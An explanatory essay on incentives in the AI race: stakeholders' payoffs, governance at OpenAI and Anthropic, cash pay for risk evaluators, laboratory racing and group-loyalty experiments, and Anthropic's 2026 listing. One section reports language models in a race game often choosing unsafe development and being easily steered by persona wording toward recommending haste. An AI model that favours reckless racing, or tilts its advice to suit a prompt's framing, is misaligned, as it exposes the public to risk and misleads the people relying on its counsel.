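Concern for other people can change whether a worker wants A to slow down. If the disaster would kill everyone, a worker who valued each of eight billion other lives at just ten cents would add $800 million to *L* and would want A to slow down. Almost anyone would say a stranger's life is worth more than ten cents, but few would give up $450,000 to lower a risk to humanity by a tenth of a percentage point, especially if they doubted that their sacrifice would lower it at all.

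Workers may also want their company to hurry because they think its rival is more dangerous. Suppose A's workers believe that a victory for B would be 2 percentage points more likely to end in disaster than a victory for A. Moving 5 percentage points of winning probability from B to A then lowers the risk by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which exactly cancels the risk A adds by hurrying. If they believe the difference is greater than 2 points, they can sincerely conclude that A makes the world safer by speeding up. B's workers can believe the same of their own company. The two groups cannot both be right about whose victory is more dangerous, and if both companies speed up, their chances of winning stay the same but the added risk remains.

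### Diversified shareholders, the public and shared suppliers

A diversified shareholder owns shares in several rivals. If *a* equals *b*, a victory for A only moves money from one of their holdings to another, so the left side of the rule is zero and any added risk makes them worse off. If *L* is $50 million, they lose $50,000 when either company speeds up and $100,000 when both do.

Diversification has this effect only if it is almost complete. A shareholder with $10 million in A still gains from A's haste unless they hold more than $9 million in B, because a difference of $1 million is enough to cover the expected loss. Companies may also discourage diversification. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI asked its investors in 2024 to avoid five other AI start-ups, which would keep their *b* at zero for those companies.

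Even fully diversified shareholders have interests that conflict with those of customers. If company A cuts its prices to win customers from company B, a shareholder in both loses B's profit on those customers and also pays for A's discount, so they would prefer both companies to charge more. They may also favour a faster race if it enlarges the market and so raises the value of both companies.

A member of the public with no stake in either company gains only if having better AI sooner is worth more to them, *v*, than the expected loss from the added risk, Δq × *L*. In the example, that loss is $50,000. Earlier AI may be worth far more than that to a patient who receives a treatment in time because of it, but it is probably worth less to people with less urgent needs if it comes only a little sooner. Many people own shares through a pension fund, but funds usually hold many companies, so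 these savers are in nearly the same position as people without shares.

Suppliers that sell to both companies gain from total spending, whichever company wins. Suppose each company that speeds up buys more chips, and its extra orders are worth $100,000 to a worker who owns shares in the chip supplier. If each speed-up also brings that worker an expected loss of $50,000, the worker's net gain is $50,000 when one company speeds up and $100,000 when both do.

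| Person (*L* = $50 million) | Only A speeds up | Only B speeds up | Both speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker at A | +$450,000 | −$550,000 | −$100,000 |
| Worker at B | −$550,000 | +$450,000 | −$100,000 |
| Shareholder with equal stakes in both | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | −$100,000 |
| Member of the public (*v* = 0) | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | −$100,000 |
| Worker at a supplier to both | +$50,000 | +$50,000 | +$100,000 |

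If companies A and B were both about to speed up, an enforceable agreement against it would benefit everyone in the table except the supplier's worker. A's and B's workers could therefore support such an agreement while their suppliers lobbied against it. A supplier that owns shares in one of the companies has interests closer to those of that company's workers, since it gains more if that company wins. A supplier with a long contract for fixed payments mainly wants its customer to survive, and may prefer caution if speeding up could bankrupt the customer.

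### Why shareholders who dislike harm still sell

The rule describes what a person wants to happen, but their decision to sell shares or stay in a job also depends on whether that decision will change anything. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used this point to explain how a company can lose its social aims even if its shareholders have the same aims, a process they called amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes their argument and applies it to AI companies.

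Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spends heavily on safety and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to raise profits by cutting that spending offers $110 a share. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. If the decision were theirs alone, they would give up $20,000 to prevent the cuts. But thousands of other people own shares, and the chance that these 100 shares will decide the outcome is perhaps one in 100,000. Refusing to sell is then worth 20 cents to them and costs $1,000, so they sell. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the bidder wins, although they would all have preferred the bid to fail.

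Hart and Zingales explain this by arguing that people give weight to a harm to the extent that they feel responsible for it, and that someone who owns a tiny fraction of a company hardly feels responsible at all. A worker at an AI company can reason similarly. If they resign in protest, they lose their salary and any unvested shares, and the company will probably move just as fast without them.

Even without a takeover bid, directors who want to keep control may cut safety spending themselves, so that no bidder can offer shareholders more by promising to cut it. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise the value of the shares, and they may drop costly social aims even when they face no threat of a takeover.

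The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should pursue profit and leave good causes to shareholders, who can donate their gains. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if someone else can repair the damage for no more than it would cost the company to avoid it. Leaving coal unburned, for example, costs less than removing its pollution from the air afterwards. A hazard that could kill most people is an extreme case, because no donation could reverse the disaster. Shareholders could still pay for independent safety research beforehand, but it would help only if the results reached the companies in time.

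One of Hart and Zingales's remedies is to let shareholders vote on company policy. A shareholder who votes for safety does not lose the $10 premium by doing so, so even a tiny chance of affecting the outcome is reason enough to vote with their conscience. A founder who fears drift can also write the social aim into the company's charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or create a board like that of a charitable foundation. These measures take power from shareholders and give it to directors or a controlling owner, so their success depends on those people's intentions.

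According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic told investors that its structure could hinder a takeover, whether by an unwanted merger, an offer to buy their shares directly, or an attempt to vote directors out.

### Workers and suppliers as superstakeholders

The Harvard Law Review argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders to protect their missions, when workers and suppliers were the greater threat. Both companies gave large claims on future profits to workers and suppliers they could not do without, whom the Review calls superstakeholders. Superstakeholders share ordinary shareholders' interest in profit but have much more power, because they can cripple the company by leaving or by withholding computing power.

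Companies create superstakeholders because they need scarce talent and computing power before they have enough revenue to pay for them. Banks rarely lend to such young companies, so the companies pay partly in shares. Owning shares changes how much risk the recipients want the company to take. Suppose a company will be worth $10 billion if it proceeds steadily, whereas a rushed strategy gives it an even chance of being worth $30 billion or going bankrupt. A worker who owns 0.01 percent of it has shares worth $1 million under the steady strategy and an expected $1.5 million under the rushed one. Someone paid only a salary gains nothing from the $30 billion outcome and could lose their job in the bankruptcy. The Review adds that skilled AI developers find new jobs easily, so the fear of losing their job does little to make them cautious.

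Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that one or two will succeed spectacularly, also have reason to favour risky strategies. They once had a reputation for restraining the companies they backed. Broughman and Wansley (2023) observe in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture capitalists increasingly give founders more control and promise not to replace them, while start-ups defy regulators and run up billion-dollar losses. Limited liability also encourages risk-taking, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does to others.

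The Review's main evidence is the reinstatement of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, days after its nonprofit board dismissed him in November 2023. Employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, a supplier with a large financial stake in OpenAI. The Review concedes that it can only speculate about the motives of those involved. The episode is better evidence of the power of workers and suppliers than of their motives, since people can defend a chief executive for reasons other than the value of their shares.

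The argument concerned private companies, so Anthropic's listing also changes part of it. A listed company can pay its staff in cash raised by selling shares to the public. After the lock-up, the period following a listing in which insiders may not sell, workers can sell their shares and invest elsewhere, which reduces the difference between *a* and *b*. New grants of shares would restore the difference.

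The Review considers giving workers more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over pay, and according to the Review, an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy judge. Timing is a harder problem because such awards typically pay out after three years, but some dangers may take much longer to appear, and few people would accept a job that paid them only decades later. The Review also cites research finding that companies set similar goals for executives so low that the executives nearly always meet them.

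Investors could instead supply cash on terms that reward the company for keeping its mission. The company would not have to repay one proposed type of bond if it met its social goals. Another type would pay low interest but give lenders shares if the founders abandoned the mission, leaving the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Either type would let a company pay its staff less in shares and make its owners bear some of the cost of drifting from its mission. The Review objects that private start-ups can find few investors willing to accept such terms. That objection is weaker for a listed company, which can appeal to ordinary savers, though they would have to finance a company whose costs run to tens of billions of dollars.

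### Who can enforce the companies' promises

OpenAI and Anthropic have used three main arrangements to protect the public, and a different group has the right to enforce each one.

| Arrangement | Duty | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation (both companies) | Directors balance profit, the interests of people affected and a stated public purpose | Shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth |
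| Nonprofit control (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's directors serve its charitable purpose | Its own directors and the state attorney general |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Trustees serve the same public purpose as the company | The company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough |

People harmed by an AI system do not appear in the last column, at least for these duties. Shareholders are the ones who can sue over the duties of a public benefit corporation, and judges rarely second-guess directors who act carefully and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out a similar weakness in Anthropic's trust. Shareholders might sue trustees whose decisions hurt the company, but probably not trustees who allowed a dangerous and profitable strategy. A state attorney general has no shares to protect, but must choose which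 cases are worth the office's time.

### Who holds the votes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a business under it to raise money. Investors agreed to limit their profits, in some cases to 100 times what they had put in. Late in 2024 the company announced plans to give up much of this structure, and in April 2025 a group of researchers, lawyers and Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. OpenAI completed a revised version of it in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation without profit caps, while the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove all of its directors. The Foundation also received about a quarter of the shares.

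The nonprofit Foundation therefore kept formal control of OpenAI, but its capacity to pay for good works now depends heavily on the company's value. Under the stake rule, it has a very large *a* and apparently little or no *b*. Its directors have a legal duty to the charitable mission, but they can serve that mission by making OpenAI more valuable as well as by making it more careful. The agreement with Delaware's attorney general is meant to limit this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

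Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The public buys Class A, which carries one vote per share, but all Class A shares together have only 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters. A single Class F share has the other 50.1 percent. The seven co-founders hold it through a company called Founder LLC, and it carries no right to profits. Issuing more shares does not reduce the Class F share's percentage of the votes.

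The founders decide by majority how to use their 50.1 percent of the votes, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct them alone. If the founders cannot agree, those votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The arrangement ends after the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the company takes back the share without paying for it after a further 450 days.

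The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share. The share carries no right to profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. In October four people filled the trust's five seats: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees do not set strategy and cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they can choose directors who would.

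Anthropic's workers, other than its founders, receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few specified matters but carry no financial rights. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have financial rights and almost no votes. Anthropic has thus kept formal power away from some of the superstakeholders that the Harvard Law Review worried about, but the companies that supply its chips and data centres still have power over it as suppliers.

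The trustees are the only people in this structure whose role gives them no stake in the company's profits. The founders each own roughly 240 million Class A shares, worth about $26 billion at the $110 the shares reached on 1 December. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which reduces their personal gain if Anthropic wins. But a higher share price also means more money for the causes they choose, so a founder who cares a great deal about those causes still has a strong reason to want Anthropic to win.

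### Do the structures change decisions?

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a legal study, Gad Weiss recommends aligned structures only if they change what companies decide and don't harm society more than they protect it, for instance by driving away the money and talent needed for useful AI. He doubts that the best-known versions meet either condition.

His main objection is that formal control is only part of control. Investors, suppliers and founders also control money, computing power and knowledge that the company needs. A director who cares only about the public may still give way to them if the company would otherwise fail. According to the Harvard Law Review, Altman acknowledged this dependence in 2023, when he told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

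Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from lack of competence. Outside directors with no shares have less reason to neglect safety, but they know less about the systems than the people who build them. Under the stake rule, trustees with no stake in either company should oppose any speedup that adds danger without enough public benefit. To apply the rule, they need an estimate of Δq, which comes largely from staff whose shares gain value when the estimate is low.

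Weiss argues that OpenAI's profit caps did little because technology companies often invest to gain early access to a system or to win customers for their data centres, so limiting their direct return leaves most of their motive intact. A cap also lowers *a* only for investors who expect to reach it, and OpenAI's may have been too high to matter. The Harvard Law Review calculates that Microsoft's $13 billion investment would have had to grow to $1.3 trillion before the limit applied.

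Weiss also argues that capping profits can make owners unwilling to give up money now for uncertain gains later, including those from stricter safety standards. This may happen, but it is hard to reconcile with the superstakeholder argument, in which a large possible payoff makes people accept danger. Which effect is stronger depends on whether owners see caution mainly as an investment in the company's future or as a disadvantage that lets a rival win.

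He considers the choice of legal form less important than it looks. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can put safety first if they can plausibly argue that doing so serves shareholders in the long run. A public benefit corporation gives directors more protection from shareholders who disagree, but does not require them to put safety first.

The companies defend their structures by saying they need both money and independence. OpenAI said it changed its structure because donations and capped profits could not pay for artificial general intelligence. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it gave its founders extra votes because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic also warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose. Once the founders' special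 share is gone, its board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once.

The founders' control protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who want quick profits. It also takes power from diversified shareholders, who should have the least to gain from beating a rival they also own shares in, and the most reason to want the race to slow. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on whether the founders and trustees care more about the public than large investment funds would. They may, since fund managers seldom press companies to earn less, but outsiders can't reliably check this beforehand.

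So far, Weiss's worry about cost has not proved serious for Anthropic. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the highest of any such company. Founder control does not deter investors either. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. But investors may have paid so much because they expect the public purpose to cost them little. A high price therefore answers the objection that these structures drive away capital, but it does not show that they protect anybody.

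Even a perfect governance structure would restrain only the company that adopted it. Workers who think the danger is exaggerated can move to a less careful rival, and investors can follow them. The Harvard Law Review concludes that citizens who consider AI a serious threat should not rely on companies to govern themselves.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Trustees, directors and regulators depend on the people who test whether a model is safe. An online forum post, *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, points out that AI companies give almost all their staff a large part of their pay in shares, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build or release. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. The post proposes paying these evaluators entirely in cash.

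If an evaluator owns shares worth $4 million and reports a danger that delays a release and lowers the share price by 10 percent, they lose $400,000. An evaluator paid only in cash would lose nothing directly. Evaluators' incentives also matter more than those of most workers, because a single report can decide whether a release goes ahead. For the same reason, evaluators cannot easily tell themselves, as small shareholders do, that their choice makes no difference.

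The strongest objection in the discussion below the post is that owning shares makes an evaluator's warning more convincing. If evaluators recommend stopping even though they would lose money, colleagues have reason to think they mean it. Other staff may also see evaluators on the same pay as everybody else as ordinary members of the company, and be more likely to accept their unwelcome findings. This would be a good argument for giving evaluators shares if they were reliably honest and selfless.

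Another commenter replied that the response to a warning should depend on the size of the risk, preferably under rules set in advance, and that a company that listens only to people who have suffered for their warnings already has a broken system for managing risk. The person who raised the objection agreed and did not expect companies to have a system that good, but still thought they should pay evaluators in cash. The objection also overlooks the warnings that are never given. A warning that requires personal sacrifice is convincing partly because some evaluators won't make that sacrifice, and their silence looks the same as a finding that the model is safe.

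Replacing shares with cash would cost much less if the company did it only for the few employees who evaluate risks. One commenter estimated that mid-level researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, so replacing the shares of 1,000 employees would take an extra $600 million a year in cash. For 50 evaluators, the same estimate comes to about $30 million a year. The company would have to define who counts as an evaluator, which is difficult when managers and researchers also influence the results of evaluations, and moving into or out of the role would become harder. A third suggestion was to pay staff in shares that gain value only if the company or the world develops AI that is both safe and hugely beneficial, though somebody would have to judge when that had happened.

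Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would not remove their whole stake in the company, because their jobs would still depend on it. Now that Anthropic is listed, its evaluators could also use the cash to buy shares, so the company would have to forbid them to own any. Evaluators from outside organisations such as METR may have neither shares nor a salary from the company, but an organisation that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to avoid offending it.

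## Laboratory experiments on racing and group loyalty

The models of the AI race and the stake rule both assume that people work out what they can expect to gain and act on it. Experimenters can check this by having people play simplified versions of these conflicts for small sums of money. Some experiments have two players race each other under a risk of disaster. Others divide players into rival groups and measure what each person will give up to help their own group win.

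### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of people recruited online to represent rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

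The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize. In every round, each player also earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the Safe player gets 0.6.

A winner who chose Unsafe may lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of this equals a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 percent chance of losing their earnings. A player who loses the race keeps their points, however often they chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10 percent for some pairs and 60 or 90 percent for others.

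The rules imply these expected earnings, in points, for one player in a race of nine rounds:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize, so playing Unsafe for a single round is very tempting against a rival who plays safe. If both players choose Unsafe every round, they tie again, and at the two higher risk levels they end up much poorer than if both had played safe. At the 10 percent risk level they end up slightly richer, so there is hardly any penalty for racing in that version of the game.

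### How people played

People chose Unsafe in about 58 percent of the rounds after the first. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: that people would play safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's taste for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The average share of Unsafe choices was 56 percent at both risk levels. The researchers measured taste for risk by having players pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and the players' picks did not predict how they raced.

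The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and people in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The gap between the two versions is barely statistically significant, and the groups differed in makeup. About 69 percent of players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. After adjustment for nationality, age and sex, the gap is no longer statistically significant. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the gap.

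Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each circumstance changed the odds of choosing Unsafe. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would choose it were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

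That estimate shrinks to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. But the players were strangers paired at random, so a shared habit of playing Unsafe probably grew out of what they did to each other in earlier rounds. The second estimate may therefore be too low.

The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 57 percent chance when one step behind. This estimate applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so being behind goes with slightly fewer Unsafe choices. Of the four main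 regressions that include race position, only this one has a significant negative coefficient, and two have small positive ones.

People who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it more often later (coefficient 0.217), though this falls just short of statistical significance. All these factors together explain little of the variation, since individuals often switched choices between rounds for reasons the regressions do not capture.

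Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which simulated players copy strategies that earn more. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and others start with one or the other and then copy the rival's last choice. When successful strategies spread quickly, constant Unsafe play dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent the most common players start Unsafe and then copy, and at 90 percent they start Safe and then copy. The predicted share of Unsafe choices falls from 98 percent at the 60 percent risk to 2 percent at the 90 percent risk, while the real players' share did not change. The model comes closest to the data when earnings have almost no influence on which strategy simulated players copy, which suggests that the real players mostly weren't calculating.

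Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment cannot test that advice, because every player had a rival and the same prize to win, and only the maximum risk changed. A version in which people develop the technology alone, or in which the loser gets half the prize, would show whether competition makes people less careful. The players' imitation of each other still matters, because it fits the assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's models that rivals respond to what they see each other do. If companies are like these players, a company that rushes will lead its rival to rush too, and showing restraint may also spread.

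### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They also reanalysed the human data and reproduced the coefficients almost exactly. This is a check on the calculations and not an independent replication, because Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54 percent, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The models also differed in how they reacted to danger:

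| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, as a calculating player would, but they still raced often at 90 percent risk. The two GPT models hardly changed their behavior. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

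Pham and colleagues found eleven typical sequences of moves in the first five rounds, which together covered 87 percent of the games. People played all eleven, but some models played only a few. All of Claude Opus 5's games followed one of two sequences, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's followed one of three. GPT-5.4-nano had the average closest to the human one, but 52 percent of its games matched none of the eleven. A model whose average matches the human average can therefore still play quite differently from any particular group of people.

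The researchers also ran races among three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Under Gan's model, in which each extra company makes all of them race harder, one would expect a steady rise. But these trials are not a real test of his prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

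It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changes the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. When the researchers showed it the arithmetic for the current round, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules were the same.

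Instructions about character had a much larger effect. In the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as extremely willing to take risks, rather than extremely cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no relation to how they played.

These results are poor evidence about how companies behave, since no company is run by a language model that has read a page of rules. They are more relevant to a company that asks such a model how fast to develop its products. The advice could depend heavily on a few words in the prompt, so an executive who wanted to go faster could easily get a recommendation to do so, perhaps without meaning to influence the answer.

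### Paying to help one's own group

The race game has no groups, so each player decides alone and keeps all the winnings, whereas a company's workers share the gains from any sacrifice they make for it. In 1992 Gary Bornstein, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, devised a game that models this sharing, called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma.

In Weisel and Zultan's version, from *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, six people form two groups of three. Everyone starts with 140 points and decides whether to contribute 50 of them. A contribution gives 30 points to each member of the contributor's group, including the contributor, and takes 30 points from each member of the other group. The contributor therefore loses 20 points, their two teammates gain 60 between them, and the other group loses 90, a net loss of 50 points across the six people.

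| Who contributes | Each member of group A | Each member of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 140 | 140 |
| All of group A, nobody in group B | 180 | 50 |
| Everybody | 90 | 90 |

A selfish player never contributes, while a player who cares only about their own group always does. If everyone in both groups is loyal to their group, they all end up with 90 points instead of 140. Two companies' workers would likewise all end up worse off if each group pushed its company to race. Yet people contribute substantial amounts in such games, according to *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*.

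In 1994 Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef tested whether rivalry itself makes people more willing to sacrifice. According to Dengler and Mahl's German seminar slides, *Experimentvorstellung* ("Presentation of an experiment"), 90 male students took part in sessions of six. Some played the intergroup game, and others played an ordinary group dilemma in which contributing cost a player as much and helped their teammates as much, but harmed nobody else. Purely selfish players would have behaved the same way in both games, and so would purely loyal ones. But the students contributed almost twice as often when they faced a rival group.

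Part of this effect comes from how people perceive the threat. In an experiment with 444 participants, Weisel and Zultan compared both games with a one-sided version, in which only one group could harm the other. Whether people contributed depended on whether the other group could harm them, not on whether they could harm it. The wording of the instructions also affected contributions. People who saw their group as the target were more willing to contribute, while people who saw themselves as individual targets tended to keep their money. If staff at AI companies react the same way, a manager would get more effort from them by calling a rival a threat to the company than by calling it a threat to the value of each person's shares.

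People can be loyal to a group without wanting to hurt its rivals. In a variant that Halevy and colleagues published in 2008, contributors can choose between two pools that help their own group equally, only one of which harms the other group. People put much less into the harmful pool. Weisel and Zultan list three later studies with the same result, the last from 2015. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* reports that people who can help the other group become less inclined to harm it.

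Whether AI workers can help their company without hurting a rival depends on the market. They can when the market is growing, by building something that brings in new customers, but in a contest over a fixed prize they can only help at the rival's expense.

### Repetition and talk

Most of the results above come from a single decision, while people work at a company for years. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren compared the intergroup game with the ordinary group dilemma over 40 rounds. At first, people contributed more when they had a rival group, which replicates the 1994 finding. Contributions then declined as players learned that contributing did not pay, and the difference between the two games disappeared.

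That decline is hard to interpret, because a player who keeps their money might be letting their teammates down or making peace with the other side. To separate the two motives, Goren and Bornstein, in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, had 120 students play 60 rounds in 20 sessions. In half of the sessions, teammates could talk to one another before each round, but not to the other group. Players contributed 63 percent of the time when teammates could talk, compared with 25 percent when they could not, and without talking they gave less as the rounds went on.

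Outcomes varied widely around the average of 63 percent. In four of the ten sessions with talk, both groups eventually stopped contributing, which left everyone as well off as possible. In three others, the groups came close to contributing everything in every round, the worst result for all six players. The remaining three fell in between. Discussion seems to have let each team act much like a single player, able to carry out either a truce or an all-out fight. Since the rules were the same in all ten sessions, a group's opening moves and its reading of the other side's intentions may decide which of the two it gets. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, too, both racing and holding back are stable over a middle range of danger.

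Companies resemble the sessions that allowed talking, since colleagues discuss their plans constantly and rivals have few chances to reach an agreement. If so, loyalty among staff would not fade as it did among strangers who did not talk. That loyalty could support a joint slowdown as firmly as a race, provided each side saw the other keep to it. But ten sessions with students are weak evidence for predicting how often either would happen.

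### Combining group loyalty with a shared danger

In the AI race game, only a winner can suffer a setback, and nobody outside the race loses anything. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player can even do better by losing narrowly. If one player chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds and the other does so in eight, the winner can expect about 12 points, while the loser keeps nearly 17. Losing would not protect a player from a shared hazard. The group games do include harm to others, but that harm is certain and falls only on an opponent who can do the same in return.

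The players' incentives also differ greatly from those of an engineer with $10 million at stake. The race game paid a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session, and the average student in Goren and Bornstein's experiment earned about $9. Players of the race game also won or lost by their own choices, while most workers have little influence over their company's speed.

An experiment that combined racing and group loyalty would need teams whose members share a prize, a danger that grows when either team hurries, and people who bear that danger without a say. For example, two teams of three could play in front of six bystanders, with each of the twelve people starting with £10. Each member of the winning team would get an extra £6. If one team hurried, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of a disaster that takes away everyone's £10 would rise by 5 percentage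 points.

A member of the hurrying team expects to gain £1.50 from the better odds and lose 50 pence from the added danger, for a net gain of £1. Each member of the other team expects to lose £2, and each bystander 50 pence. Together, the twelve people expect a net loss of £6. The experimenter could make each player's choice count by picking one member of each team at random and letting that person's decision set the team's speed.

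The most informative step would be to pay some team members the £6 whichever team wins. Like fully diversified shareholders, they would gain nothing from their team's victory, so the stake rule predicts that they would rather not hurry. If they hurried anyway, they would be acting out of loyalty or a liking for winning, not for money. Running the same game without the bystanders would show whether concern for outsiders holds people back. Letting the teams talk to each other in some sessions would show whether they could agree to slow down and whether they would keep the agreement.

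## What financial records show about who gains

Under the stake rule, a person's interest in a race depends on how much richer they would be if their own company won. Outsiders used to have to guess at that amount because the leading AI start-ups were private. Anthropic had to disclose much of this information to list its shares, and since 19 November 2026 outsiders have been able to value the holdings daily from the market price.

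### The listing of 19 November 2026

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing. According to Mint, existing shareholders supplied only 23.65 million of those shares, so nearly all the money went to the company. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. The banks managing the offering then used an option to buy 147 million more, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

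Trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 that day and $88.30 the next. By then, an investor who bought at the opening had lost 21 percent, while one who paid $83 was 6 percent ahead. The table uses the $83 price to compare the main holdings.

| Group | Shares, or rights to shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' options and share awards | 2.8 billion | $232 billion |
| Amazon | 1.9 billion | about $160 billion |
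| Google | 1.8 billion | about $150 billion |
| The seven founders | about 1.65 billion | about $137 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | $94 billion |

Two suppliers, Amazon and Google, together hold shares worth more than all the workers' awards, and they paid far less per share than the public did. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and promised up to $20 billion more. It invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, so a $1,000 note became shares worth about $40,000 or $16,000 at the listing price.

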